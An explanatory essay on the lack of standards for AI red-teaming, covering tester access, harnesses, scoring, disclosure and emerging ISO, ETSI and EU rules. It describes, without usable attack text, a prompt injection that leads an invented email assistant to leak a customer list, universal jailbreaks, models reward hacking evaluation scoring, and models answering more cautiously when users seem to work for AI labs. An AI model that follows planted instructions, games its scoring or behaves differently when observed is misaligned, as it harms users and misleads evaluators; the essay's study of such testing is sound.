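# Why AI red-teaming has no settled standards: tester access, vulnerability categories and the disclosure of findings

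## What is AI red-teaming, and what would a standard for it have to settle?

AI red-teaming is the practice of attacking an AI model or system, with permission, to find its flaws before anyone else exploits them. People, software or both can carry out the attacks. A model is the trained program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output. A system is the model plus the software, data and tools around it. A flaw is any behaviour that could cause harm, and a security vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit.

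AI developers, governments and independent researchers all red-team AI systems, but they have no common method. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. The instructions to testers varied along thirteen dimensions, including the definition of harm, the target and the time allowed, which ran from thirty minutes to two weeks. Two exercises that look for the same class of harm in the same system may give testers almost entirely different instructions.

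### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in red-teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game adopted by the Prussian army in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, ran simulations in which red stood for the Soviet Union. The practice spread to computer security in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency began using red teams on classified systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes the US government's cybersecurity definitions, still describes a red team as a group "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack" on an organisation.

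Success is harder to define when testing an AI system than when attacking a computer network, where the team usually either gets in or does not. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's AI red team, founded in 2018, came to look for offensive or false content as well as security holes. In 2022, Google DeepMind used a language model to write test cases that exposed bad behaviour, OpenAI brought in experts to probe its image generator DALL·E 2, and Anthropic paid crowdworkers to provoke harmful answers, leaving them to judge what counted as harmful. In October 2023, a US executive order, since revoked, defined AI red-teaming broadly enough to include "harmful or discriminatory outputs", unforeseen undesirable behaviour and the risk of misuse.

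Not everyone accepts the wider meaning. One security practitioner told Singh and colleagues that people in that field look at work on fairness or transparency and say "that's not really red-teaming". In a related complaint, *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean* (2023), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, likened typing clever requests into a chatbot to stress-testing software and pointed out that this leaves out attacks such as stealing the model itself. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI red-teaming should become a branch of the older security practice, since attackers go for the weakest link, whether that is a model or ordinary software. Opponents of this view hold that AI is fundamentally different and needs its own reporting centres and bounty programmes. The Frontier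 Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, concedes that the definition is unclear. As a result, a customer who asks for "red-teaming" could receive either an attempted break-in or a week of provocative questions to a chatbot.

### How it differs from benchmarks, penetration tests and audits

A benchmark scores a model on a fixed set of tasks, whereas red-teamers change their approach according to what the model does. CSET examined 23 red-teaming resources and related tools and warned that benchmark-style tools may miss behaviour that emerges only over several turns of conversation.

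Penetration testing is closer to red-teaming. A glossary from the University at Albany (2019) describes it as authorised testing in which evaluators mimic real attacks to get around the security features of an application, system or network. A traditional red team also examines the people and procedures around the technology. An audit, by contrast, compares an organisation's records and conduct with criteria fixed in advance. Red-teaming can begin without such criteria, and AI red-teaming mostly has.

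Red-teaming cannot certify safety. CSET, reporting on a December 2024 workshop, wrote that a successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but an unsuccessful one does not prove that there is none.

### Who does the testing

A developer's own staff can start earliest and know the system best, but they are judging their employer's product. Developers therefore also hire outside testers, who may be individuals or organisations. OpenAI uses outsiders to run independent evaluations and review its methods, and has outside specialists try the model on tasks from their own work. All of them work under terms on confidentiality and publication. An embedded tester is an outside tester who works on the developer's premises with some access to its internal systems.

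Government institutes form another group. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the one that recurs most often in developers' reports.

Some researchers test AI systems without being invited. They usually work with the public product and have no contract, so it is hard to call their testing "authorised". A developer can give them permission through a safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue, ban or report researchers who test in good faith within stated rules.

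### Two weeks with an email assistant

In this invented example, a firm with 400 employees has built an email assistant on a model it rents from an AI developer. The assistant reads each employee's inbox, summarises it, drafts replies and can send them. Before switching it on for everyone, the firm hires three outside testers for two weeks.

A red-teaming exercise begins with a threat model, which describes the system, the likely attacker and the harm to look for. In an example from CSET, outsiders use prompt injection to make a company's assistant send them private data. They plant instructions in material the assistant reads, and the assistant follows them. A company that chooses this threat leaves out the possibility that the assistant deletes important mail by mistake, with no attacker involved. CSET compares the choice to a bank testing its vault. A red team with lockpicks will learn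 about the locks, but not whether someone could persuade an employee to open the door.

The testers get black-box access, so they see only inputs and outputs. Grey-box access would let them see or change some of the internals, and white-box access all of them. The firm cannot offer white-box access because it only rents the model.

On the fourth day, the AI developer replaces the model with a newer version. The testers can start again, finish on the old version or split the remaining time, and no rule requires any of these. There is also no rule for the harness, the set of tools, prompts, memory and control software around a model during a test. The harness affects elicitation, the effort to draw out the strongest performance or worst behaviour a model can show. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites an AISI test of hacking ability in which raising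 the computing budget tenfold improved performance by up to 59%, with scores still rising at the largest budget. A weak result may therefore reflect a small budget rather than a safe system.

The next choice is whether to test with safeguards on or off. Safeguards are anything meant to stop harmful use, including refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, and account monitoring. The assistant has a filter that blocks suspicious mail. Testers learn what an attacker would meet today if they leave the filter on, and what happens once somebody gets past it if they turn it off. OpenAI reported that in 2026 AISI tested models with their cyber filters off to measure underlying capability. CSET's workshop report suggests testing guarded and unguarded versions side by side when the aim is to judge the safeguards. Some developers go further and keep a helpful-only model, a version without refusal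 training, to measure what the model can do.

The firm must also decide whether its own employees count as possible attackers, and it decides to trust them. If it did not, the testers should try jailbreaks, which are inputs or techniques that make a model give help its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests. The user is normally the attacker in a jailbreak but often the victim in a prompt injection.

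Late in the first week, a planted message leads the assistant to draft a reply to a stranger with the customer list attached, but the draft is not sent. One tester calls this a failure, since a hurried employee might press "send". The firm's manager replies that no data has left the firm. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found that studies seldom define what counts as a successful attack. They re-examined ten test prompts from an earlier study, all supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activity. They judged that answering one would clearly violate the policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline.

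Writing a definition into the testers' brief would settle the argument over the draft, but it might also make their attacks less successful. Feffer and colleagues gave an AI attacker 45 versions of red-teaming instructions and ran 22,500 simulated attacks. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm and less often when they included explicit definitions of it. Human testers may react differently, but the firm's wording could plausibly affect what the team finds.

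In the second week the testers get the assistant to send the list, but only about once in every hundred attempts, because a model can respond differently to the same input. How serious this is depends on how many tries the attacker gets. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. For *p* = 0.01, that is about 40% for fifty attempts and 98% for an attacker who writes to all 400 employees.

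Published figures hide the same difference. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study of Llama 2, a 2023 Meta model, in which one attack method scored 0.89 and another 0.31. The first score used the best of 392 responses to each prompt and the second used a single response, so the scores do not show which method is better.

Red-teaming also requires a way to score the responses. More than half of the tools in CSET's survey used an AI scorer, and none explicitly provided for human scoring. Even a fairly accurate scorer can make two systems with the same failure rate look different. In a worked example from Chouldechova and colleagues, both systems fail half the time, but a scorer that is right in 80% of cases produces failure rates of 46% for one and 60% for the other, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each.

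When the two weeks end, the testers tell the firm what they found, but a standard would also have to settle who else should hear. The weakness lies partly in the rented model, so other businesses may have it too. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the affected companies first, keeps the finding private for an agreed period (an embargo) so that they can fix it, and then publishes. Computer security has long used this arrangement, but a small change to the code often fixes the problem there. An embargo that lasted until the assistant was immune to prompt injection might never end. Sinha and colleagues point out that many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix, and they expect that such cases may need longer timelines.

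The last choice is what to publish. The firm's contract includes a redaction right, which lets a developer remove material from an outside tester's report before publication. The firm could release the whole report, a single reassuring sentence or nothing. Ji and Shea-Blymyer, in *Improving AI Red-Teaming by Systematizing Red-Teaming Reports*, interviewed 17 practitioners, who agreed that a report should give the threat model, details of the method, the harms found and information that helps fix them. Their agreement is encouraging, but nobody is required to follow it.

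Suppose the firm had hired a different team, which tried each attack once and counted only messages that the assistant sent. That team would most likely have reported no failures, while the first team could report a 98% chance of a leak under a mass mailing. Both reports would be accurate, but a reader who saw only their headlines would think they described different products.

### Standard, guide and law

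People use the word "standard" loosely in this debate. The European Union (2024), in its regulation on standardisation, reserves it for a technical specification that a recognised standardisation body has adopted and "with which compliance is not compulsory". In April 2025, ISO/IEC, a joint effort of two international standards bodies, registered a project to develop one for AI red-teaming. Anyone may write a voluntary guide without such a body, as OpenAI did with its playbook, and anyone may ignore it. A law is compulsory within its jurisdiction and can make a standard binding by referring to it. A contract can do the same for its parties. If a suitable standard had existed, the email firm could have written it into the testers' terms.

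One argument against standardising at all comes from Singh and colleagues, who argue that a red team is useful because it works outside routine, and that a checklist would make it less effective. This objection applies to prescribing the attacks, but less strongly to requiring testers to state which version they attacked, which safeguards were on, how many times they attacked it, and what they counted as a failure.

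A modest standard of that sort would still leave open harder questions about access (how much of a system testers may see and change), coverage (which flaws they must look for), severity (how to grade what they find) and disclosure (who learns of the findings, and when).

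## Why have developers not settled on a common method?

Developers have known for years that they lack a common method. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six exercises, including Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4 and a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON, and found no agreement on their scope, their structure or how to judge the results. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's red team, still acknowledged "many open questions" about how to run such operations. Some of the reasons are technical and would hinder even developers who wanted a common method. Others relate to testers' training and what their employers stand to lose.

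### The thing being tested keeps changing

In most early exercises, a tester typed a request and somebody judged the model's answer. In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI explains that this is no longer enough because current models use tools, keep track of information over many steps and act inside larger workflows. An email assistant that sends out a customer list has failed through its action, even if the accompanying message is polite.

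AI models have quickly become better at multi-step cyber attacks. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on a 32-step attack against a simulated corporate network. With the same computing budget, GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8.

Tests become outdated as models improve. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the nonprofit evaluator METR, tracks one of the best-known measurements. METR times human experts on software tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model would succeed half the time, called the model's time horizon. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A standard that had adopted those tasks a year earlier would already need new ones.

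Models may also behave differently depending on who seems to be testing them. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, describes an August 2026 experiment by Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, which gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but users who appeared to work for AI labs got more cautious answers. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do. A tester who appears to work for a developer could therefore see slightly better behaviour than the public gets.

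There is also disagreement about how much of the surrounding organisation to test. Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to examine seven stages of a system's life, from the first idea to retirement, and to begin by asking whether the problem needs AI. A team that followed this advice would spend much of its time on planning documents and product decisions, and its report would be very different from a list of successful jailbreaks.

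### One answer proves little

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to each of four small open models twenty times, varying the temperature and the random starting point. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests produced different decisions on different runs, such as a refusal on one and full or partial help on another. Even at temperature zero, which should remove the randomness, the figure was 5% to 12%, though some of that came from inconsistency in the AI model that judged the responses.

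Nearly nine in ten requests about copyright got unstable answers, by far the highest share of any category, while none of the fifteen about self-harm did. Larsen suggests that answers vary most where the harm is debatable. The models were much smaller than the leading ones, and Larsen sent plain requests with no attack added, so the percentages may not hold in other tests. Even so, two competent teams could send the same request to the same model and report opposite results.

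Repeating each test helps, but then the teams must agree on how to count successes. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a model received each of 50 harmful requests a hundred times. Counting every reply without a common refusal phrase as a success gave at least one success for every request, a rate of 100%. Some of these supposed successes were incoherent text. The author read the outputs and informally judged the rate to be about 42%.

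*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against merging the success rate for either one attempt or many with the success rate over a conversation of several turns. "Many attempts" is also ambiguous, because an attacker who resends nearly the same message will usually gain less from repeated attempts than one who learns from each refusal.

### Results depend on the harness and the budget

Testers usually set the budget as a cap on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Raising the cap from 10 million to 100 million tokens produced the gain of up to 59% in AISI's hacking test. This took more money but no special skill from the person running the model. If performance is still improving at the cap, OpenAI recommends that testers report the score as a lower bound.

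A fixed token cap also distorts comparisons, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of the longest hacking tasks that leading models can complete four times out of five. The estimate was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. Measured progress over the past year was also about 60% faster at the larger budget. On a set of healthcare tasks, however, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. The gains from extra computing seem largest where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code.

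The harness also affects test results. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when the harness condensed earlier work to keep the important parts available. A tester who left out that feature would have understated what the model could do.

Scores can also be too high. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting the scoring, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI reports that the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR removed those successes.

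The problem was worse with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) got 11.3 hours with its usual method, which counts cheating as failure. It got 71 hours when it discarded the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. A standard could have specified which figure to publish, but METR did not consider any of them a robust measurement.

### Different claims need different tests

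OpenAI sorts testers' claims into three kinds: what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold, and how it compares with another model. The email firm could reasonably want all three.

If the firm asks whether the model behind its assistant could break into a company network, it is asking about capability. The testers should therefore use the best harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have, because anything less could make the model look weaker than it is.

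If the firm is choosing between two models, the testers should use the same tasks, scoring and budget for both. They also need to choose one harness, or a fixed set of them, before they start. Otherwise one model could score higher because somebody spent longer tuning its tools.

To find out whether a safeguard works, testers must imitate the attacker the firm fears. AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that produced forbidden hacking help across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. A team that tried only simple prompts might have missed it and called the safeguards strong. OpenAI adds that testers with far more resources than any likely attacker would exaggerate the danger.

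These requirements conflict because a harness tuned to one model makes comparisons with others unfair, while a harness that suits every model may understate what the best model can do. No single procedure could support all three claims, so a common standard would need at least three.

The scheme is useful but has gaps. OpenAI leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment, meaning a model's tendency to act against its developer's intentions. It also asks outside testers of its models to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent. That makes sense because OpenAI's customers are likely to use Codex, but a rival would probably choose its own product, so each developer could end up with a different baseline.

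### Security testers and safety testers

Computer-security teams normally begin with rules of engagement, a written agreement with the organisation under test that sets the scope, the threat model, the limits on what the team may do and the legal terms. Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teams should do the same. The organisation would offer testers a safe harbour and let them publish after an embargo, provided they stayed within the agreed bounds and disclosed their findings responsibly.

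Sinha and colleagues support the argument with a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on traditional security red-teaming. None of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, when such an agreement should be made, and none of the security papers reported an attack on an AI component. Sinha and colleagues also describe a failure of coordination. Researchers discovered a way to extract training data from language models and told OpenAI, which fixed the weakness in its own models, but Google later released models with the same weakness.

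The reply is that many AI harms involve no attacker and have no patch. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 pilot with NIST in which 457 US residents enrolled to test three systems. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel adviser make factual errors and a film guide reveal spoilers. An ordinary user could encounter any of these failures by asking an honest question.

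People also disagree about what counts as harm. Of the 104 research papers that Feffer and colleagues surveyed in 2024, 69 dealt only with risks whose definition or seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech, and only 19 dealt solely with risks that nearly everyone would consider unacceptable, such as leaking private data. Security teams rarely have this problem, because a network's owner can decide who is allowed in.

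Sinha and colleagues accept that some AI flaws have no fix, but argue that security engineers have managed such flaws before. Engineers cannot fully remove Spectre, a class of weakness in modern processors, or replace the insecure protocol that directs traffic across the internet, so they block the known attacks and add further layers of defence. For harm that involves no outside attacker, Sinha and colleagues suggest treating a misbehaving model somewhat like a disloyal employee, and consulting psychologists when users' mental health is at risk.

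The objection applies less to the rules of engagement than to the rest of the proposal. An agreement about scope, legal protection and publication is as useful to someone testing for bad travel advice as to someone testing for intruders. The emphasis on imitating realistic adversaries transfers less well, because a team that starts from a list of likely attackers will tend to overlook people who are harmed without being attacked. Adding psychologists to the team will not help if the threat model already excludes those people.

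### What developers stand to lose

Thorough testing takes time that developers may not want to spend before a release. METR runs each task six times, for about a thousand runs, and then has several people review the suspicious ones. The process takes at least one to two weeks. METR lacks the capacity to cover every model, and its May 2026 update listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among those without an estimate. A standard that required this much work before every release would take the most time from developers who release most often.

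Developers also have a reputational reason to keep control of the method. All six exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed in 2024 found problematic behaviour, but none led the developer to withhold the model, and only half led to published examples of the problems. The researchers suggested that an internal team might never recommend blocking a release because of conflicting interests, while an outside team might recommend it but lack the power to enforce it. They concluded that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk would "verge on security theater".

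Spelda and Stritecky (2025) argue in *Security practices in AI development* that because red-teaming cannot guarantee safety, its role is partly to make developers' safety claims acceptable to the public and to regulators. Their argument is about what the practice achieves, and they do not show that any developer has deliberately resisted a standard. But a developer that benefits from saying "we red-teamed it" has little reason to want a method that would let customers see which developers did it badly.

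Fear of lawsuits is harder to document. A report showing that a developer knew about a flaw before release would help people suing over it. A standard could increase the legal risk for a developer that tested less than it required, though it could also give a careful developer a defence. The available evidence is indirect. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the GPT-5.6 Sol report before METR could publish it. METR understood this as a check for confidential material and did not change its conclusions, but it noted that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information. Either fear of lawsuits or a wish to protect trade secrets could explain why a company would want that power.

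Outside testers now get more access and information than they did in 2024. In the older cases, most testers could only send requests to a model and read the answers, although some experts received versions without safeguards. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also gave METR the model's raw reasoning and information about incidents inside the company. Reporting advice has improved too. The 2024 review ended with a list of questions for red teams about matters such as the version tested, the access granted and the resources used. Much of that list reappears in OpenAI's playbook.

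Developers still set the terms. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes a pilot scheme for outside evaluators that appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised.

### Would an early standard do more harm than good?

Sinha and colleagues report their opponents' view that forcing AI red-teaming to follow cybersecurity practice would impose the wrong structure during a period of rapid change. AISI's earlier estimates of hacking ability, which used a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, give this worry some support. If a standard had made that cap compulsory, developers could now comply fully while reporting a time horizon of about 2 hours for models that manage 14 hours with more computing.

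Without a standard, weak tests can pass as strong ones. Lee (2024), in *No Safety Without Standards*, noted that people often described red-teaming as "more art than science" and that no shared practice allowed meaningful comparison between models. A developer can still spend two days on simple prompts, find nothing and truthfully announce that it red-teamed the model. This matters more now that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, as CalMatters reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). If the law requires a test but nobody has defined an adequate one, two days of simple prompts might be enough to comply.

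The case for waiting to set standards is good if they would fix numbers or lists of tasks, but much weaker if their rules can adjust. When METR enlarged its set of tasks and changed the software that runs them, it announced the change and retested models with the new setup, so readers could still compare them. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which testers would find by checking whether more computing power still extends what a model can do. Anyone drafting a standard, including ISO/IEC, could require this check without specifying the size of the budget, and could require testers who run out of money before reaching that limit to label their result a lower bound.

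Such a rule would be expensive to follow. AISI notes that on one set of programming tasks from the research group Epoch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not. Few independent testers could afford to do that routinely. According to Kennedy and colleagues, most people able to red-team at scale already work for the AI labs, and a demanding standard would strengthen the labs' position further unless someone paid for outsiders' computing.

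## Which standards, guides and laws exist, and what do they leave open?

More than a dozen documents now deal with AI red-teaming or outside testing more generally. Most describe how to organise an exercise, and they largely agree on that. Very few settle how much of a system testers may see, which flaws they must look for, or who should be told the results. The EU's rules go furthest, but they apply to very few companies. The people who drafted the relevant chapter said in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the EU's AI law, that they had assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 providers.

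### Guides for running an exercise

Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body, published a voluntary guide in September 2024 that divides red-teaming into fifteen steps, from setting up a team to checking whether fixes have worked. In between, the team writes risk scenarios, which describe what could go wrong, and turns them into attack scenarios, which describe how somebody might cause it. For the email assistant, "a stranger receives the customer list" would be a risk scenario, and planting a message would be one way to cause it. This order should discourage a team from choosing attacks just because it already knows how to perform them.

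OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, looks at more of the technology around the model. Its *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) covers four areas of testing: the model, the way a company has implemented it, the underlying infrastructure, and the system's behaviour while it runs. The follow-up, *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), came out in October and divides an exercise into eight phases. A team plans the exercise, gathers information about the target, maps where an attacker could get in, and attacks. It then tries to keep the access it has gained, assesses the damage, writes a report and moves on to repairs.

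The manual is meant to cover safety as well as security, but its phases come from the older practice of breaking into networks. One phase is about keeping access to a system after breaking in. Someone testing whether a travel assistant gives dangerous advice has no such access to keep, and could skip that phase without losing much. But the tester would still need a method for deciding which advice counts as dangerous, and a sequence of phases cannot provide one.

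NIST's guidance is voluntary too. Its *Generative AI Profile*, from July 2024, recommends red-teaming as one of several ways to test a system, and NIST also maintains a catalogue of attacks on AI. More recently, NIST offered to write the first draft of a broader standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). The outline is deliberately general because testing methods are changing so fast. NIST does not expect to recommend specific methods and wants a framework that helps people design tests for their own systems. It would then hand the draft to a standards body and have no more influence than any other contributor.

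The large developers want something more specific, at least for their own products. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) asked for an appendix on advanced general-purpose AI, since some tests these models need make little sense for narrower systems. That is reasonable, because a program that sorts X-rays does not need to be tested for its ability to plan a cyber attack. However, the Forum also pointed NIST to its own technical reports as a record of existing practice. An appendix built mainly on those reports would make the largest developers' current practices the official benchmark for judging them.

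### The international standard is still a draft

Project 42119-7, which ISO/IEC registered in April 2025, is the closest thing to a future international standard for AI red-teaming. ETRI, a South Korean research institute, proposed it and serves as its editor, according to The Asia Business Daily's *ETRI Leads International Standards for AI Safety and Trustworthiness*. The draft has a three-phase process and borrows from ISO/IEC's existing software testing standards. Its official scope applies to every type of AI system and covers definitions, risks, attack methods, planning and running an exercise, and procedures for reporting findings. The scope does not mention how much access testers should get, or whether anyone outside the organisation should see the report.

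ISO/IEC 42119-7, the planned standard on red-teaming, is probably some way from publication. ISO gives each project a stage code that rises as the work advances. Codes in the 20s mean early drafting, and 60 means publication. In June 2026, ISO still listed the red-teaming project at 20.00, the code for a newly registered project. In August, sixteen months after registration, the German standards body's page still described it as an approved work item. Other parts of the series are further along. ISO has published an overview of AI testing, and a part on verification and validation has reached stage 50.

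Even the finished document will be a technical specification, which ranks below a full international standard. ISO publishes technical specifications when a subject is still developing or experts are not yet ready to agree on a standard.

One unresolved dispute in the drafting is whether red-teaming should find flaws or measure how often they occur. Suppose a tester gets the email assistant to leak the customer list once. To find more flaws, the tester should record the leak and try something new. Measuring this flaw would mean repeating the same attack several hundred times to learn that it works about once in a hundred attempts. A team with two weeks cannot do much of both. A customer comparing two products needs the measurement, while an engineer repairing one product will often learn more from a varied list of failures.

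Singapore proposed another ISO project, 42119-8, on benchmarking and red-teaming generative AI with standardised tests, as SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems* reports. According to ISO, 42119-8 will treat red-teaming as a way to assess quality, including safety, and will build on 42119-7. Quality assessment needs results that people can compare, so if 42119-7 treats red-teaming as an open-ended search, 42119-8 will have to add its own rules for measurement. Both projects were at the same early stage in June 2026.

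The drafters also disagree about whether to test the model or the whole system built on it. A model may follow a planted instruction every time, yet the assistant built on it could still be safe if an employee must approve each message. Software around a cautious model can also show private mail to the wrong person. A test of the model is useful to every business that rents it, but the email firm has to test the system to learn whether its own customers are at risk. It may be best to allow both and require testers to state which they tested, though the drafters would then have to write two sets of methods.

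### A European security standard

ETSI, a European standards body, published EN 304 223, a baseline cybersecurity standard for AI that covers both models and systems, in late 2025. Woolslayer, in *Europe's New AI Security Standard*, describes it as closely aligned with a voluntary code that the UK government completed in January 2025. The standard applies to organisations that develop or operate AI systems in use, and excludes models built purely for academic research.

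ETSI's standard separates "shall" requirements from "should" recommendations, but no law yet makes even the "shall" requirements compulsory. National standards bodies across the EU were due to adopt the standard by late 2026, and Woolslayer expects it to influence regulators, auditors and purchasing departments.

ETSI requires developers to test a system's security before releasing it, and operators to test it again before deploying it. The tests should cover misuse, manipulation and attempts to extract sensitive information. ETSI encourages organisations to use independent testers with relevant expertise but, at least in Woolslayer's account, doesn't specify how much access they should get. Organisations must also repeat their evaluations over time and treat a major update as a new release. The rule on updates would have helped the email firm when the AI developer replaced the model on the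 fourth day. If the new version counted as a major update, the firm could not have relied on tests of the old one.

ETSI is most specific about disclosure. It requires every organisation that develops or operates an AI system to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which explains how outsiders can report a weakness and how the organisation will handle the report. Developers must provide fixes where possible and tell the businesses that operate their systems about them. They also need a contingency plan for weaknesses that are hard to fix.

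A company could probably meet the first of these duties with an email address and a short page of text. Woolslayer advises companies to add safe-harbour wording and response times, but presents these as good practice rather than as ETSI requirements. Woolslayer works for HackerOne, which sells disclosure programmes and AI red-teaming, and so has a commercial reason to stress this part of the standard. Even so, a public policy gives uninvited researchers somewhere to send their findings, which many AI systems still lack.

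The ETSI standard covers cybersecurity, so it is little help to someone who finds that a chatbot encourages self-harm in users who ask for support. This flaw doesn't involve an attack, and a security team might reasonably decide that someone else should handle the report.

### The EU's rules for the most capable models

Some red-teaming is a legal duty in the EU. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, to carry out and document adversarial testing. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 basic arithmetic operations. Providers must follow standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, but ISO/IEC has not yet finished one for red-teaming.

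The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* fills part of the gap. The European Commission released it on 10 July 2025 as what CSET calls a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. A provider can refuse to sign, as Meta did, but must then show another way that it complies. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the legal duties the Code covers took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them by demanding information, gaining access to models or ordering recalls began a year later. That power gives the voluntary Code more force than any of the guides.

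Its Safety and Security chapter names four risks that need particular attention: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation (ALLAI, 2025). Signatories must also consider other risks on that scale, including those to public health and fundamental rights. They must develop scenarios for each risk they identify and analyse it, using model evaluations among other methods. Red-teaming is one kind of evaluation they can choose.

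The chapter covers providers of models, not the systems that other businesses build on them. The email firm would have no duties under it, although its supplier might. The leaked customer list would probably also fall outside the four named risks, because the chapter concerns harm on a much larger scale than a serious failure affecting one company and its customers.

Signatories must appoint independent outside evaluators unless one of two exemptions applies. The first covers a model that is "similarly safe" to another already shown to comply, and the second covers a developer that cannot find a qualified evaluator. Both have a sensible purpose, since a small update may not need a full outside test and good evaluators are scarce. But the developer makes the initial case for its own exemption, and letting developers cite the shortage as a reason not to hire evaluators could prolong it.

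The Code requires that evaluators have adequate time, which it puts at 20 business days or more for most model evaluations. It also requires "appropriate" access, but defines this much less precisely. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Code recognises three grades of good practice, any of which may count as appropriate. The lowest is "best practice", roughly what developers of such models already accept as the best way to handle a risk. The next is "the state of the art", at the front of current research, and the highest is "more innovative" methods that go further.

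If best practice, the lowest grade, depends on what developers accept, they can keep it low by all offering outsiders the same limited access. The drafters seem to have anticipated this, because signatories recognise that they will often need to adopt at least the state of the art unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Charnock and colleagues argue that best practice corresponds to black-box access and the state of the art to grey-box access. On that reading, a signatory with a risky new model should often let outsiders see some of the model's internals. This correspondence is not in the Code, so a developer could dispute it. The Commission has had enforcement powers only since August 2026.

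Under the Code, signatories disclose mainly to the regulator. They send the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before they release it. According to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the law firm BCLP, they must also report serious incidents, within two days if a model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. They have to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

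These deadlines start when harm has occurred. A universal jailbreak that a red-teamer finds before anyone has misused it is not a serious incident in this sense, so the two-day and five-day limits do not apply. The jailbreak might appear in the next report to the AI Office, but the red-teamer could not use the incident rules to make the developer hurry.

### Terms for outside evaluators

In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside testing organisations, wrote AEF-1, a voluntary standard that sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations. One condition, which Charnock and colleagues quote, is "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated".

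This sensibly ties access to the claim under test. A team checking whether a public chatbot gives out forbidden instructions may need only the chatbot, while a team checking whether a model hides its abilities may need to see its reasoning or internal activity. AEF-1 gives evaluators grounds to decline an assignment they cannot do properly. But it does not list which kind of access suits which claim, so a developer and an evaluator could both endorse the standard and still disagree about what access is sufficient. Even so, Charnock and colleagues think shared standards of this kind would save the two sides some time in negotiation.

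Governments have also started writing guidance for evaluators. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) brings together institutes from ten members, including the EU, Japan, the UK and the United States. It began in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes and has since refocused on the science of measurement. Its best-practice document for outside evaluators appeared in July 2026. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) presents the document as the Network's first. Because it is guidance, developers don't have to open their models to evaluators who follow it. The Network's focus on measurement also puts it closer to people who want red-teaming to measure flaws than to those who want it to find them.

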